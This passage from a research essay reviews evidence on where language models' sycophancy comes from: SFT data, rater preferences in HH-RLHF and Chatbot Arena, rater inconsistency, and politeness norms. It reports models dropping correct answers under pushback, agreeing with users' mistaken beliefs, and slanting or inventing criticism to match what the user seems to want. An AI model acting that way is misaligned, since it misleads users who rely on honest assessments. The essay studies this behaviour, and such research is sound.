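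The PPO results partly support this view. After Alpaca, the model opposed the topics in at least 14% of its answers on average, and PPO raised opposition by 36 points. After WildChat, where Llama rarely opposed anything, PPO raised it by 5. But PPO also did little to raise support after WildChat. Llama already supported action on climate change in at least 40% of its answers, yet support rose by only 5 points. Something other than a shortage of answers to reinforce must have limited PPO, most likely the penalty for diverging from the starting model, since stances moved further when Bhatia and colleagues reduced it.

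### Where the lean comes from

Part of the lean toward approval comes from the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Bhatia and colleagues searched two SFT datasets, Alpaca and WildChat, for items similar to their test questions and labelled the stance of each. In Alpaca, 61.9% of these items supported the topic, while in WildChat 62.8% were neutral. Models' stances shifted quickly to match, often within the first tenth of training. On immigration, the small Llama became 38 points more neutral after training on WildChat and 15 points more supportive after training on Alpaca. Two models with identical pretraining can therefore start preference training with different leanings, and a developer could choose different SFT examples to make the starting model less agreeable.

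Raters could still be the cause of the lean under this view. ChatGPT wrote the answers in WildChat and text-davinci-003 wrote those in Alpaca, and OpenAI had already put both models through preference training. If those models learned to approve from their raters' judgments, a new model trained to imitate them would learn to approve too, before any rater had judged it. The starting model's lean toward approval would then come from the preference training of an earlier model.

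Google DeepMind has shown that traits can pass from one model to another through training answers, though it hasn't shown this for approval. Its researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash's pretrained model on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts and varied which model had written the answers. The new model expressed doubt that the year was 2026, as Gemini models tend to, when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when it was trained on the answers that normally accompany those prompts. Deleting the prompts that involved dates hardly reduced the trait, whereas replacing Gemini's answers to them with another model's removed it. If approval spreads the same way, filtering flattering answers out of SFT data may work poorly unless better answers replace them.

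A deeper source could be human language itself. In *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias* (2014), Dodds, Frank and colleagues had people rate 100,000 words from 24 collections of text in 10 languages, and found that positive words outnumber negative ones in every language. They also found that this bias is largely independent of how often people use a word. An earlier study of English by the same group, *Positivity of the English language* (2011), found only a very limited tendency for common words to be more positive. Because common and rare words are about equally skewed, the running text that language models learn from must be skewed too. A surplus of positive words confined to rare vocabulary would barely affect them, since common words appear far more often in that text.

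This may not explain much. It concerns single words, so it can account for tone at most, and an answer can have a warm tone and still disagree.

### Whether pretrained models already defer to users

Agreement in a model that has had no SFT or preference training would be more direct evidence. Researchers have disagreed about whether this occurs since 2022, when Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave models a short biography of a user with stated opinions, followed by a question with two possible answers. Large pretrained models strongly favoured the answer that matched the user's view, and RLHF neither strengthened nor removed this tendency. Perez and colleagues suggested that models learn it from online discussions among people who already agree. The following year, an independent researcher reran one of the tests on OpenAI's pretrained models and found that they matched the user's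 view 52% to 57% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Only some of OpenAI's later, instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that such studies disagree partly because they count changed answers. A model changes its answer when the effect of the user's claim is larger than the model's initial preference for its own answer. A finished model may change its answer less often than its pretrained version only because its initial preference was stronger, even though the user's claim affects it just as much.

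So Yao and colleagues measured the two separately, in 13 versions of open models taken from successive stages of training. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and the researchers measured how far the sentence shifted the probabilities. Every pretrained model gave weight to the claim, and gave it more weight when it came from a professor than when it came from someone described as usually wrong.

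Pretrained models, however, largely kept their answers when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every later version, including those trained with SFT alone, dropped correct answers more often than its pretrained version did, even among answers it had held with equal certainty.

Deferring to a professor is often sensible, and a model that predicts text should expect answers to agree with an expert's hint. Dropping a correct answer because someone doubts it without giving a reason is closer to sycophancy, and on this evidence models pick up that habit after pretraining.

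Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on every major stage of three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. These are the ranges across the models:

| Test | Pretrained | After SFT | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer under pushback | 59–78% | 51–61% | 45–64% | 43–68% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 71–72% | 80–92% | 82–92% | 92–94% |
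| Affirms the user when giving advice | 41–53% | 75–84% | 74–88% | 74–87% |

Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. By far the largest rise came with SFT, on the advice test. Perez and colleagues devised the opinion test, and these pretrained models agree with users well above chance, as theirs did. The OpenAI models in the 2023 rerun were older, and newer pretraining data contain far more chatbot output, which may explain some of the difference.

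The first row conflicts with Yao and colleagues, who found that pretrained models rarely gave way, but the procedures differ a good deal. Yang and colleagues used four increasingly forceful rebuttals, ending with invented citations, and had another model grade free-form answers. A pretrained model that drifts from its answer in a long exchange could appear to have yielded.

Yang and colleagues also looked for the source in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activations that corresponds to agreeing with the user and measured how strongly each dataset activated it. In all three models, the four highest-scoring datasets were SFT datasets, and there was also much more SFT data than preference data. They conclude that preference training plays a secondary role.

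That is fair for these models, but percentage points understate changes near the top of the scale. Tülu 3's agreement with stated opinions rose from 84.8% to 92.0% in preference training, which doubles the odds of agreement and nearly halves how often the model disagrees. All three models also learned from fixed pairs, by DPO or a closely related method, so the results are weak evidence about PPO against a reward model fitted to human choices.

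*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for OLMo 3, whose rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled in the DPO stage. Yang and colleagues also found increases for OLMo 3 on all three tests, but of only 2 to 4 points, so the size of the effect evidently depends on what one measures.

The proposed cause is a difference in sycophancy between the models that wrote the preferred and rejected answers. Part of OLMo 3's preference data pairs an answer from a stronger model with one from a weaker model, and training on those pairs alone raised agreement more than training on the full set did. Across 15 further DPO runs, the trained model was more sycophantic when the model that wrote the preferred answers was more sycophantic than the one that wrote the rejected ones. If this explanation is right, preference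 training can add approval that was neither in the starting model nor in any rater's judgement.

### Gemini without its later training

The best evidence from large commercial models comes from Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026). It compared the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only SFT after pretraining. The two sets had very similar scores on most safety measures, which surprised the researchers.

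The tests described in the post cover moral dilemmas, refusal of harmless requests, unsafe answers to harmful ones, awareness of being tested, and cheating on a programming task, but not sycophancy. The researchers also had automatic judges look for several behaviours in 50,000 user prompts, but they don't name these behaviours in their description. The result therefore makes it more plausible that SFT sets Gemini's level of approval, but doesn't prove it.

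Readers also pointed out that the comparison doesn't separate SFT from pretraining. One commenter suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety may be weak, in which case leaving it out would change little. The team warns against extending the finding to other model families.

### A test that starts from the other side

The case for the starting lean depends heavily on small models. The label-swapping results cover models of 3 and 4 billion parameters, and Perez and colleagues found that agreement with users increases with model size. The label-swapping results also concern stances on public questions, not criticism of the user. A model that readily learns to argue against immigration might still be slow to learn to tell users that their business plan won't work.

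Nearly every comparison also starts from a model that already leans towards support or neutrality, so the starting lean and any general advantage of support would both make support easier to instill. The two explanations can be distinguished only when the starting model leans towards opposition, which is nearly the case for the death penalty. The published changes imply that the pretrained 3-billion-parameter Llama opposed it in at least 39% of answers and supported it in at most 30%. SFT on WildChat then made most answers neutral, but the DPO that followed raised opposition by 81 points when opposition was rewarded and support by only 30 when support was rewarded. In Qwen the gains were 50 and 16, and after SFT on Alpaca they were 49 and 11.

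The starting-lean view predicts this result, whereas a general advantage for support would produce the opposite. But the evidence covers only one topic, and the model that wrote the training pairs may have argued more convincingly against executions than for them.

A proper experiment would give one model SFT on mostly critical answers and another SFT on mostly approving ones, matched so that each leans equally far. Both models would then train on the same pairs of feedback on users' own work, once with the critical answer preferred and once with the approving one. If the starting lean explains the difference, criticism should be as easy to entrench in the first model as approval is in the second. If the model that began with the critical lean still learned approval more easily than criticism, something other than the starting lean would have to explain it.

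## The view that raters reward approval

If raters tend to choose the approving answer, training can move a model towards approval without the model already favouring it. On this view, models approve because people like approval, and the same training would have made them critical if people had liked criticism as much. The best evidence for this view is records of what people chose.

### Agreement as a predictor of raters' choices

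The most influential study of such records comes from Anthropic. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the better of two answers. For each pair, GPT-4 judged which answer had more of each of 23 qualities, such as truthfulness, friendliness, optimism and agreement with the user. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to the crowdworkers' choices:

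P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. Each φ records which answer had more of a quality (+1 for A, −1 for B, 0 for neither), and each α is the weight of that quality in raters' choices. Using only this short list of qualities, the fitted model predicted 71.3% of held-out choices. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same dataset predicted about 72%.

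Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters chose, though an assertive manner was a better predictor in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made raters more likely to choose an answer. With everything else equal, no single quality changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

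A six-point advantage would still matter. If raters prefer one kind of answer 56% of the time, its reward is about 0.24 higher than the alternative's. With β = 5, a model that starts out evenly split between the two would end up giving the preferred kind 77% of the time.

However, the regression may overstate raters' preference for sycophancy. GPT-4 judged agreement with the user's preferences as well as their beliefs, so a meat-free recipe for a user who had mentioned being vegetarian would count as agreement, and raters ought to reward that. GPT-4 also supplied the truthfulness labels. If it sometimes misjudged which answer was true, and users were usually right, the regression would attribute some of the raters' preference for accuracy to agreement.

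### Mistakes that sound convincing

A second experiment by Sharma, Tong and colleagues removes that ambiguity, because the user is always wrong. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They paired each prompt with three answers: a bare correction, a correction that explained the mistake, and a sycophantic answer that argued for the misconception. To make the sycophantic answers persuasive, they generated 4,096 candidates for each prompt and kept the one a reward model scored highest.

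The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time. When five crowdworkers compared each pair of sycophantic answer and explained correction, they tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

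The 95% figure is less worrying than it sounds because it comes from comparing an unexplained correction with the best of thousands of arguments, and people have good reason to prefer an answer with an explanation.

Most crowdworkers who picked the wrong answer were probably fooled by it, which is a simpler explanation than a liking for agreement. None of them was the user who held the misconception, so the sycophantic answer didn't flatter them. They also had no internet access, and the hardest items included the claims that a tangent touches a curve at exactly one point and that people share more genes with their siblings than with their parents. Such errors favor approval whenever the user is mistaken, even if no rater likes approval for its own sake. Fact-checking tools would help a rater who has been fooled but not one who prefers answers that agree with the user.

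### Feedback on users' own work

The same study tested whether finished assistants adjust their feedback to please the user. Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B commented on maths solutions, arguments and poems, first with no hint of what the user thought, and then again after the user added a sentence such as "I wrote the poem" or "I really dislike the argument". GPT-4 judged which comment was more positive.

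Feedback became more positive when users claimed to have written the text or to like it, and more negative when they said they disliked it. In one example, Claude 2 assessed an argument about why the sun looks white from space. It called this a strong scientific argument for a user who liked it, but told a user who disliked it that the premise was flawed and that, contrary to the argument, sunlight does contain a true mix of colours.

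The assistants could criticise, and even invented faults when the user seemed to want them. They seem to have learned to agree with the user more than to be positive in general. The two often coincide, because people who ask about their own work usually hope it is good.

These tests can't show where the habit came from, so Sharma, Tong and colleagues also tracked Claude 2's behavior during reinforcement learning. Over that stage, it gave more biased feedback and more often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But when they used the same reward model for best-of-N selection, the selected responses repeated those mistakes less often and agreed less often with wrong answers that users had suggested. If raters had trained the reward model to score every kind of agreement higher, both procedures should have increased all three behaviors.

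### Votes in Chatbot Arena

Most evidence on tone comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In April 2025 the site's operator, Arena, published an analysis of whether emotional expression wins votes. Arena had Gemini 2.0 Flash classify the tone of each model's side of a conversation into five categories, from very negative to very positive, and told it to ignore the user's messages. Arena then added tone and the number of emojis to a logistic regression that already controlled for length and formatting.

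A positive tone strongly increased votes, while neutral and negative tones reduced them. Adjusting for style and sentiment lowered the rankings of Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, both known for expressive answers, and raised the ranking of Claude 3.7, which had a plainer style. The analysis also gives simple win rates between tones, which the last column below converts into reward gaps with the Bradley-Terry formula.

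| Comparison | First tone wins | Implied reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive against negative | 78% | 1.27 |
| Very positive against neutral | 64% | 0.58 |
| Very negative against negative | 65% | 0.62 |
| Very negative against neutral | 54% | 0.16 |

The first two rows fit the view that people reward approval, and the gaps are several times larger than the one for agreement in HH-RLHF. The other two rows don't fit. If voters simply preferred warmth, very negative answers should come last, but they beat both neutral and negative ones. Arena suggests that some users ask for abuse, with prompts such as "Roast me", and reward a model that plays along. If so, harsh answers may win because they give users what they asked for. Voters may also find flat answers dull and prefer strong emotion, whether positive or negative.

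The analysis is observational, as the team acknowledges, and the simple win rates need particular care. A model that writes warmly may also write better, so wins due to quality can be attributed to warmth. The regression partly addresses this by estimating each model's strength separately, but it can't rule out that a model's warmer answers are also its better ones.

The tone categories are also a poor measure of criticism that would help someone improve a draft. The instructions to Gemini describe a negative tone as slightly dismissive, mildly critical or frustrated. A civil, useful correction could easily count as neutral or even positive, while a curt refusal to help might count as negative. Arena users tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content, according to Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025). Some of the penalty for negative tone may therefore be a penalty for refusing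 to answer.

### Data in which tone hardly counts

Other analyses give tone a much smaller role. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, examined 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena. A language model judged which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait, and the researchers compared those judgements with the human votes. Their measure, called strength, works out as

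strength = relevance × (2p − 1)

where relevance is the share of pairs in which the trait separates the two answers, and p is the share of those pairs in which the voter chose the answer with more of it. A strength of zero means that the trait had no bearing on the votes.

The five traits voters encouraged most were structured formatting (0.17), length (0.16), factual correctness (0.11), more examples (0.10) and confident statements (0.10). Enthusiasm was not among them. Voters penalised concise answers, evasive answers, refusals and admissions of uncertainty. None of these traits concerns warmth, but several are relevant to criticism. An honest reviewer often has to admit doubt, and voters' preference for confidence discourages that.

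Expert raters share these leanings, though more weakly. Findeis and colleagues also analysed MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged each of 10,000 conversations. The preference for length had a strength of 0.30 to 0.32 among experts, 0.37 among non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. Preferences for structured formatting and formal language followed the same order. Experts' preferences may have been weaker because they relied less on simple cues. A developer who replaces human raters with a model to save money may therefore strengthen these leanings.

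Raters may still care about a trait with a low strength, because the measure depends on how often the trait comes up. Suppose one answer flatters a mistaken user in 5% of pairs, and voters choose it in 80% of those. The strength would be 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, far below the figure for formatting, even though voters strongly favour flattery when they see it. Ranking traits by strength is therefore a good way to find what drives most votes, but it is a poor guide to how people vote when a user is wrong or has written something bad.

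Sentiment also matters very little in HH-RLHF, the dataset that Sharma, Tong and colleagues used. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, report a correlation of about 0.017 between an answer's sentiment and whether the rater chose it. That puts the chosen answers only about 0.03 standard deviations above the rejected ones in sentiment. Chosen answers contained slightly more joy and love, and rejected ones slightly more anger.

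This probably understates the effect. HH-RLHF stores each answer together with the conversation that led up to it, and the average length that Oprea and Bâra give, about 950 characters, suggests that they scored the whole text. The two versions of a conversation are identical up to the last reply, so much of the text they scored was the same in both. But even a much larger correlation would be small, and it wouldn't contradict the finding about agreement, because an answer can take the user's side in a neutral tone.

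*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the preferences that a dataset can measure from those that its raters express, which helps to reconcile the two sets of results. A rater choosing between two equally enthusiastic answers can't show a preference for enthusiasm. The Arena votes in *Feedback Forensics* date from June to August 2024, and the 2025 sentiment analysis began from the observation that recent models had become more expressive. Voters may have liked enthusiasm all along but had fewer chances to choose it when models were less expressive.

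Movva and colleagues find the preferences with sparse autoencoders, which break a text's numerical representation into features that people can name. The abstract of *What's In My Human Feedback?* reports that a small number of these features account for most of the preference signal across seven datasets. The related *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* attributes much of the signal in six datasets to five to ten features. Raters therefore seem to apply a few fairly simple tastes, so developers can look for the harmful ones and correct them. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples in the Arena data, safety improved by 37% without reducing general performance.

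The evidence that raters reward agreement is stronger than the evidence that they reward warmth. The effect of agreement remained after adjusting for 22 other qualities, including truthfulness, while the effect of warmth is large in one analysis and close to zero in another. We can infer little about praise from either, because none of these datasets consists mainly of people showing their own work and asking what is wrong with it.

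### A model built for voters

Developers also act on beliefs about what people reward. Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025, while an experimental version was competing in Chatbot Arena. Users noticed that the two versions behaved differently. Findeis and colleagues gave the released model the same prompts and compared its answers with the Arena version's published ones.

The Arena version was more enthusiastic, with a strength of 0.95, which implies that it was the more enthusiastic of the two in at least 95% of pairs. It was also longer (0.97), used more bold and italic text (0.96), engaged more actively with the user (0.95) and used more personal pronouns (0.94).

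Someone at Meta presumably expected this manner to win votes, and Arena's analysis suggests that it did, since the experimental version dropped in the rankings after adjustment for style and sentiment. But the enthusiasm came with length and formatting, which Arena voters reward most reliably, so it may have contributed little. Meta's choice is therefore better evidence of what a developer thought people wanted than of what they wanted.

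It also shows that voters' tastes can influence a model before any preference training on their votes. A company that chooses between candidate models by their Arena scores is doing something like best-of-N sampling, with whole models in place of single responses.

### Raters who wrote the prompt

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters reward agreement more when judging answers to their own questions, but they have not tested this.

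They define rater bias using only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one, since only these can teach a reward model to prefer agreement to correction. For each pair, they take the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, then average over all the pairs. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers is positive exactly when this average is positive.

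The average log-odds can differ from a count of wins, because a few strong rejections of sycophancy can offset many mild preferences for it. Suppose that raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs, but only 2% of the time in a tenth, where the flattery is absurd. The nine pairs contribute 0.41 each and the tenth contributes −3.89, so the average is about −0.02. The reward model therefore learns a very slight preference for correction, even though most raters chose agreement in nine of the ten pairs.

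The average might be positive when the user is wrong because a rater finds the agreeing answer kinder or feels that it spares the user embarrassment, an explanation related to theories of politeness. Or the rater may hold the same mistaken belief and choose the answer that matches it. Shapira and colleagues call this self-agreement, and it depends on who does the rating. Someone who writes a sincere prompt holds the belief it expresses, but an independent rater may not.

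With invented numbers, suppose that raters who share a mistaken belief choose the agreeing answer 80% of the time, and that raters who don't share it choose that answer 30% of the time:

| Who rates the answers | Share who hold the belief | Choose the agreeing answer | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people who wrote the prompts | 100% | 80% | 1.39 |
| Independent raters, uncommon mistake | 30% | 45% | −0.20 |
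| Independent raters, common mistake | 90% | 75% | 1.10 |

For an uncommon mistake, switching to independent raters reverses the sign of the gap, so the same prompts and answers would train a model to correct people instead of agreeing with them. But independent raters hardly help with a mistake that nearly everyone makes. This may partly explain why the independent crowdworkers in the misconceptions experiment still went wrong on the hardest misconceptions.

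Existing datasets don't settle the matter. Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, but they differ from paid raters in many other ways. In the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, crowdworkers also rated answers to their own prompts, but *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes their task as getting harmful responses from the model and then choosing the less harmful of two. People trying to provoke a model often don't believe what they write, so self-agreement hardly applies.

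A proper test would be easy to run. Independent raters could judge the same pairs of answers as the people who wrote the prompts, and any difference in average log-odds between the two groups would show how much authorship matters. Feedback on personal work is the natural place to start, because people have more at stake in their own essays than in a fact about tangents.

### Whether ratings record a preference at all

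All of this assumes that raters have preferences to record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that they often don't. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion on, and that small changes in wording can change their answers.

They looked for the same thing in ratings of AI using PRISM, a dataset of conversations on contested topics that people scored from 0 to 100. In about 20% of the 683 cases they found where one person had rated two nearly identical items, the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later.

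In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, one rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request worded differently.

Inconsistency of this kind doesn't by itself favour approval. Random choices pull every win rate towards 50%, which would make any preference look weaker than it is. If voters truly favour a warm answer 64% of the time but choose at random in one case out of five, the recorded rate falls to 61% and the reward gap from 0.58 to 0.46. The inconsistency is also in scores on a scale, and a person whose scores vary may still choose consistently between two answers side by side. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many such choices, especially between a clearly better answer and a worse one, probably rest on stable preferences.

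Proponents of this view argue that raters' errors lean in one direction. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the rest, and leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. People without firm views may be more permissive. The difference could also be an artefact, because careless scores average out near the middle of the scale, which would look permissive if most of the prompts were plainly harmful. Either way, the result concerns leniency towards dangerous requests, which is quite different from praise for a weak essay.

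If many raters erred in the same direction, the problem would be more serious, because collecting more ratings would not remove the error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) that strain on raters is one source of such error. Much data labelling involves disturbing material, high quotas and little support, and they suggest that distressed raters may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation over answers that move on to advice.

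Proponents of this view calculate that a small bias in raters could produce a larger one in the model. Suppose that raters make 20% of their judgements under strain, and that strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer. The average shift across all judgements is then 0.2 × 15 = 3 points. Raters who would otherwise be evenly divided now choose the validating answer 53% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.12. With β = 5, a model that began evenly split would give the validating answer 65% of the time after training.

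The numbers are only illustrations, and there is no direct evidence that this happens to people who compare chatbot answers. The evidence about strain comes mainly from content moderators, who remove violent and abusive material. But the hypothesis leads to two predictions that don't follow from a general liking for warmth. Models should become more validating mainly in conversations about distress, loneliness or loss, and hardly at all when someone asks for a fact. Raters' preference for validation should also grow with the amount of disturbing material they have seen. Outsiders can test the first prediction on public models, but testing the second requires records of individual raters' work that only the companies and their contractors hold.

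## The view that models have learned human politeness

Raters who choose the gentler of two answers may be applying the manners they use with other people, rather than favouring approval for its own sake. On this view, criticism threatens the standing of whoever receives it, so people soften it, delay it or leave it out. A language model learns this habit from the text it imitates, and again from raters who mark down bluntness. Part of the tendency to approve would then be ordinary courtesy, and a gentle review would not imply that the model rated the work highly.

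### Face and the weight of a criticism

The sociologist Erving Goffman used the word "face" for the positive image of themselves that people hold when they deal with others. The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson built their theory of politeness on this idea, dividing face into the wish to be liked and approved of (positive face) and the wish to be free of impositions (negative face). *Does Machine "know" interpersonal pragmatics?* (2026) explains that many everyday acts, including disagreement, criticism, advice and correction, threaten one or the other.

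A speaker who has a criticism to make can choose how openly to make it. Suppose that an essay's introduction is too long:

| Strategy | What the critic might say |
|---|---|
| Bald | "The introduction is too long." |
| Positive politeness (affirm the hearer) | "You write so well that a shorter introduction would really show it off." |
| Negative politeness (reduce the imposition) | "This may just be me, but you could perhaps trim the introduction a little." |
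| Off the record (hint) | "I couldn't wait to get to page two." |
| Silence | Nothing about the introduction |

Brown and Levinson held that the choice depends on the weight of the threat, which *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) gives as a sum:

weight = social distance + hearer's power over the speaker + how serious an imposition the culture considers the act

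*Politeness: Some Universals in Language Usage*, by Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, estimates how much a remark such as a criticism threatens the hearer's self-image. This weight is the sum of the social distance between speaker and hearer, the hearer's power over the speaker, and how serious an imposition their culture considers the remark. Brown and Levinson meant the sum only as an approximation. Speakers choose less direct wording as the weight increases. A chatbot's users are strangers and customers, so a model that had learned this norm would have reason to soften nearly everything.

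### Reluctance to pass on bad news

People hesitate to deliver bad news even when they did nothing to cause it. Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this the MUM effect, for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". In their 1970 experiment, participants had good or bad news for someone called Glen. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, the design ruled out other reasons for silence, such as how Glen had treated the messenger or an obvious reward or punishment for delivering the message. Participants were more likely to pass on news that seemed pleasant for Glen. But Vaswani (2014), in *Behaviour Change*, recounts that all except one delivered the message once Glen prompted them, so most of the reluctance was a delay rather than a refusal.

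If people withheld bad news only to protect themselves, raters comparing two chatbot answers would have no reason to prefer the softer one, because they have little to fear from the user. Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, asked students to imagine that they had glimpsed a close friend's exam result. On a seven-point scale, their reluctance to share it averaged 5.4 if the friend had failed and 2.3 if the friend had passed. Fear of distressing the friend predicted reluctance far better than fear of being blamed, with standardised coefficients of 0.79 and 0.12. A rater can feel similar concern for a user they will never meet, though probably less strongly than for a close friend.

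### What politeness predicts

Politeness theory predicts that models should still criticise, but indirectly. Their criticism should be weaker when the hearer has higher status, vary by language, and become more direct when the author of the work is absent. A general preference for positivity would instead lead models to favour praise regardless of who the user was, and to rank false praise above gentle criticism.

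A formal model of polite speech shows why indirect criticism can beat both bluntness and flattery. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, use a version in which a speaker scores each possible remark:

score = w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × impression

Information is the log of the probability that the listener works out the speaker's true opinion. Kindness is the star rating the listener would infer. Impression measures how well the remark shows the mix of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project. The speaker is more likely to choose a remark with a higher score.

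Suppose a cake deserves one star out of five, and the speaker doesn't care what impression they make. "Terrible" means exactly one star, "not amazing" could equally mean one, two, three or four, and "good" means four or five.

| Remark | Information | Kindness | Score, equal weights (0.5 each) | Score, 0.7 on information and 0.3 on kindness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Terrible" | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
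| "Not amazing" | −1.39 | 2.5 | 0.56 | −0.22 |
| "Good" | −∞ | 4.5 | −∞ | −∞ |

A speaker who cared only about kindness would say "good", but one who gave any weight to being informative would not, because "good" would leave the listener with no chance of guessing the truth. When the two goals have equal weight, "not amazing" scores slightly higher than the alternatives. In the experiment for which psychologists developed the model, people who were trying to be both kind and informative did describe one-star cakes this way.

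Murthy and colleagues gave language models the same scenarios and a choice of eight remarks. Without further instructions, commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI strongly favoured informative remarks. When told to make someone feel good, they shifted towards kind remarks much more than people given the same goal did. This counts against the view that models are too polite by default. However, the test only asks for a single phrase, and *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) notes that such models of speech cannot capture the variety of strategies people use when they write freely.

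The same researchers tracked two open models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, through preference training. Both gave more weight to kindness after training on HH-RLHF, which records human choices, than after training on UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from a model. This is consistent with the idea that models learn politeness from human raters. But the difference between the two starting models persisted regardless of the dataset. Every run also began with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, and all the PPO runs used the same reward model, so the extra kindness in those runs may have come from imitating the preferred answers.

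### False claims from students and professors

The most detailed test of these predictions is *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), which tested seven models on 2,685 false statements from a multilingual exam benchmark, split evenly among English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. In some prompts, the user asked whether the statement was true. In others, a student asked for related search terms, or a professor asked for academic papers. The prompts also varied the source of the false claim, from the internet or a friend to a textbook or the professor's own research.

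A language model then labelled phrases in the answers as explicit refutation ("is false"), indirect pushback ("is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification"), praise or confirmation. Its labels agreed fairly well with those of native speakers, though less well for indirect pushback than for praise.

The models still criticized, but often indirectly. They objected in 65.3% of their answers to students and professors, and typically fewer than half of those objections included an explicit refutation. In 29.4% of all the answers, they mixed pushback with affirmation, usually affirming first. Explicit refutation was more common when the user had asked whether the statement was true. Politeness would explain this, since someone who asks has not committed to the claim and loses little face if it is wrong. Relevance would also explain it, because a verdict answers a yes-or-no question but not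 a request for search terms.

The results on status are harder to interpret. Students tended to get explicit refutations more often than professors did, as the theory predicts, but the students wanted search terms and the professors wanted papers, so the two groups differed in more than rank. Models also objected less to a claim from a textbook than to one from a friend, and when they did object, they were more indirect about claims from authoritative sources. A textbook has no feelings to protect, but it is usually right, so a model may reasonably hesitate to contradict it. Yao and colleagues found that pretrained models already give extra weight to a professor's suggested answer, so apparent deference to rank may be deference to expertise. A better comparison would be between a chief executive and a chemistry student who are both wrong about chemistry, because the executive has status without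 expertise.

Language made a difference too. In Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba, most answers that pushed back did so only indirectly. The researchers link this to the common view that speakers of these languages are less explicit than speakers of English and German. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes systems trained mainly on English as tending towards direct, Anglophone norms, so models that applied English manners in every language would not produce this result. Another possible cause is weaker factual knowledge in a language such as Yoruba, which would give a model good reason to hedge.

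Five of the seven models praised most in Hindi. If they had copied the manners of each language's speakers, they should have praised more in English than in Hindi, because sociolinguists report that compliments are common in American English and more restrained in South Asian cultures.

Tact may not explain all of the missing criticism. When the researchers made answers begin with "Wait a minute", models objected more often, and in English some objected as often as when the user had asked for a verdict. The phrase may have prompted them to check claims they would otherwise not have checked. But it also makes an objection the natural way to continue, and it led models to object to some true statements.

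### When the artist is listening

For people, the prediction about absent authors has good experimental support. In *Truth and Investment*, DePaulo and Bell (1996) had 94 students choose the two paintings they liked most and the two they liked least from a set of 19. Each student then discussed the four with an art student, who said that one of the liked paintings and one of the disliked ones was her own work or a personal favourite. The choice within each pair was random, so any difference in what the students said came from her attachment to the painting. The researchers told some students to be honest and others to be polite, and gave the rest no instructions.

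| Instructions | Said they disliked a disliked painting, if special to the artist | Said so if it was not special |
|---|---|---|
| Be honest | 62% | 56% |
| None | 40% | 64% |
| Be polite | 22% | 47% |

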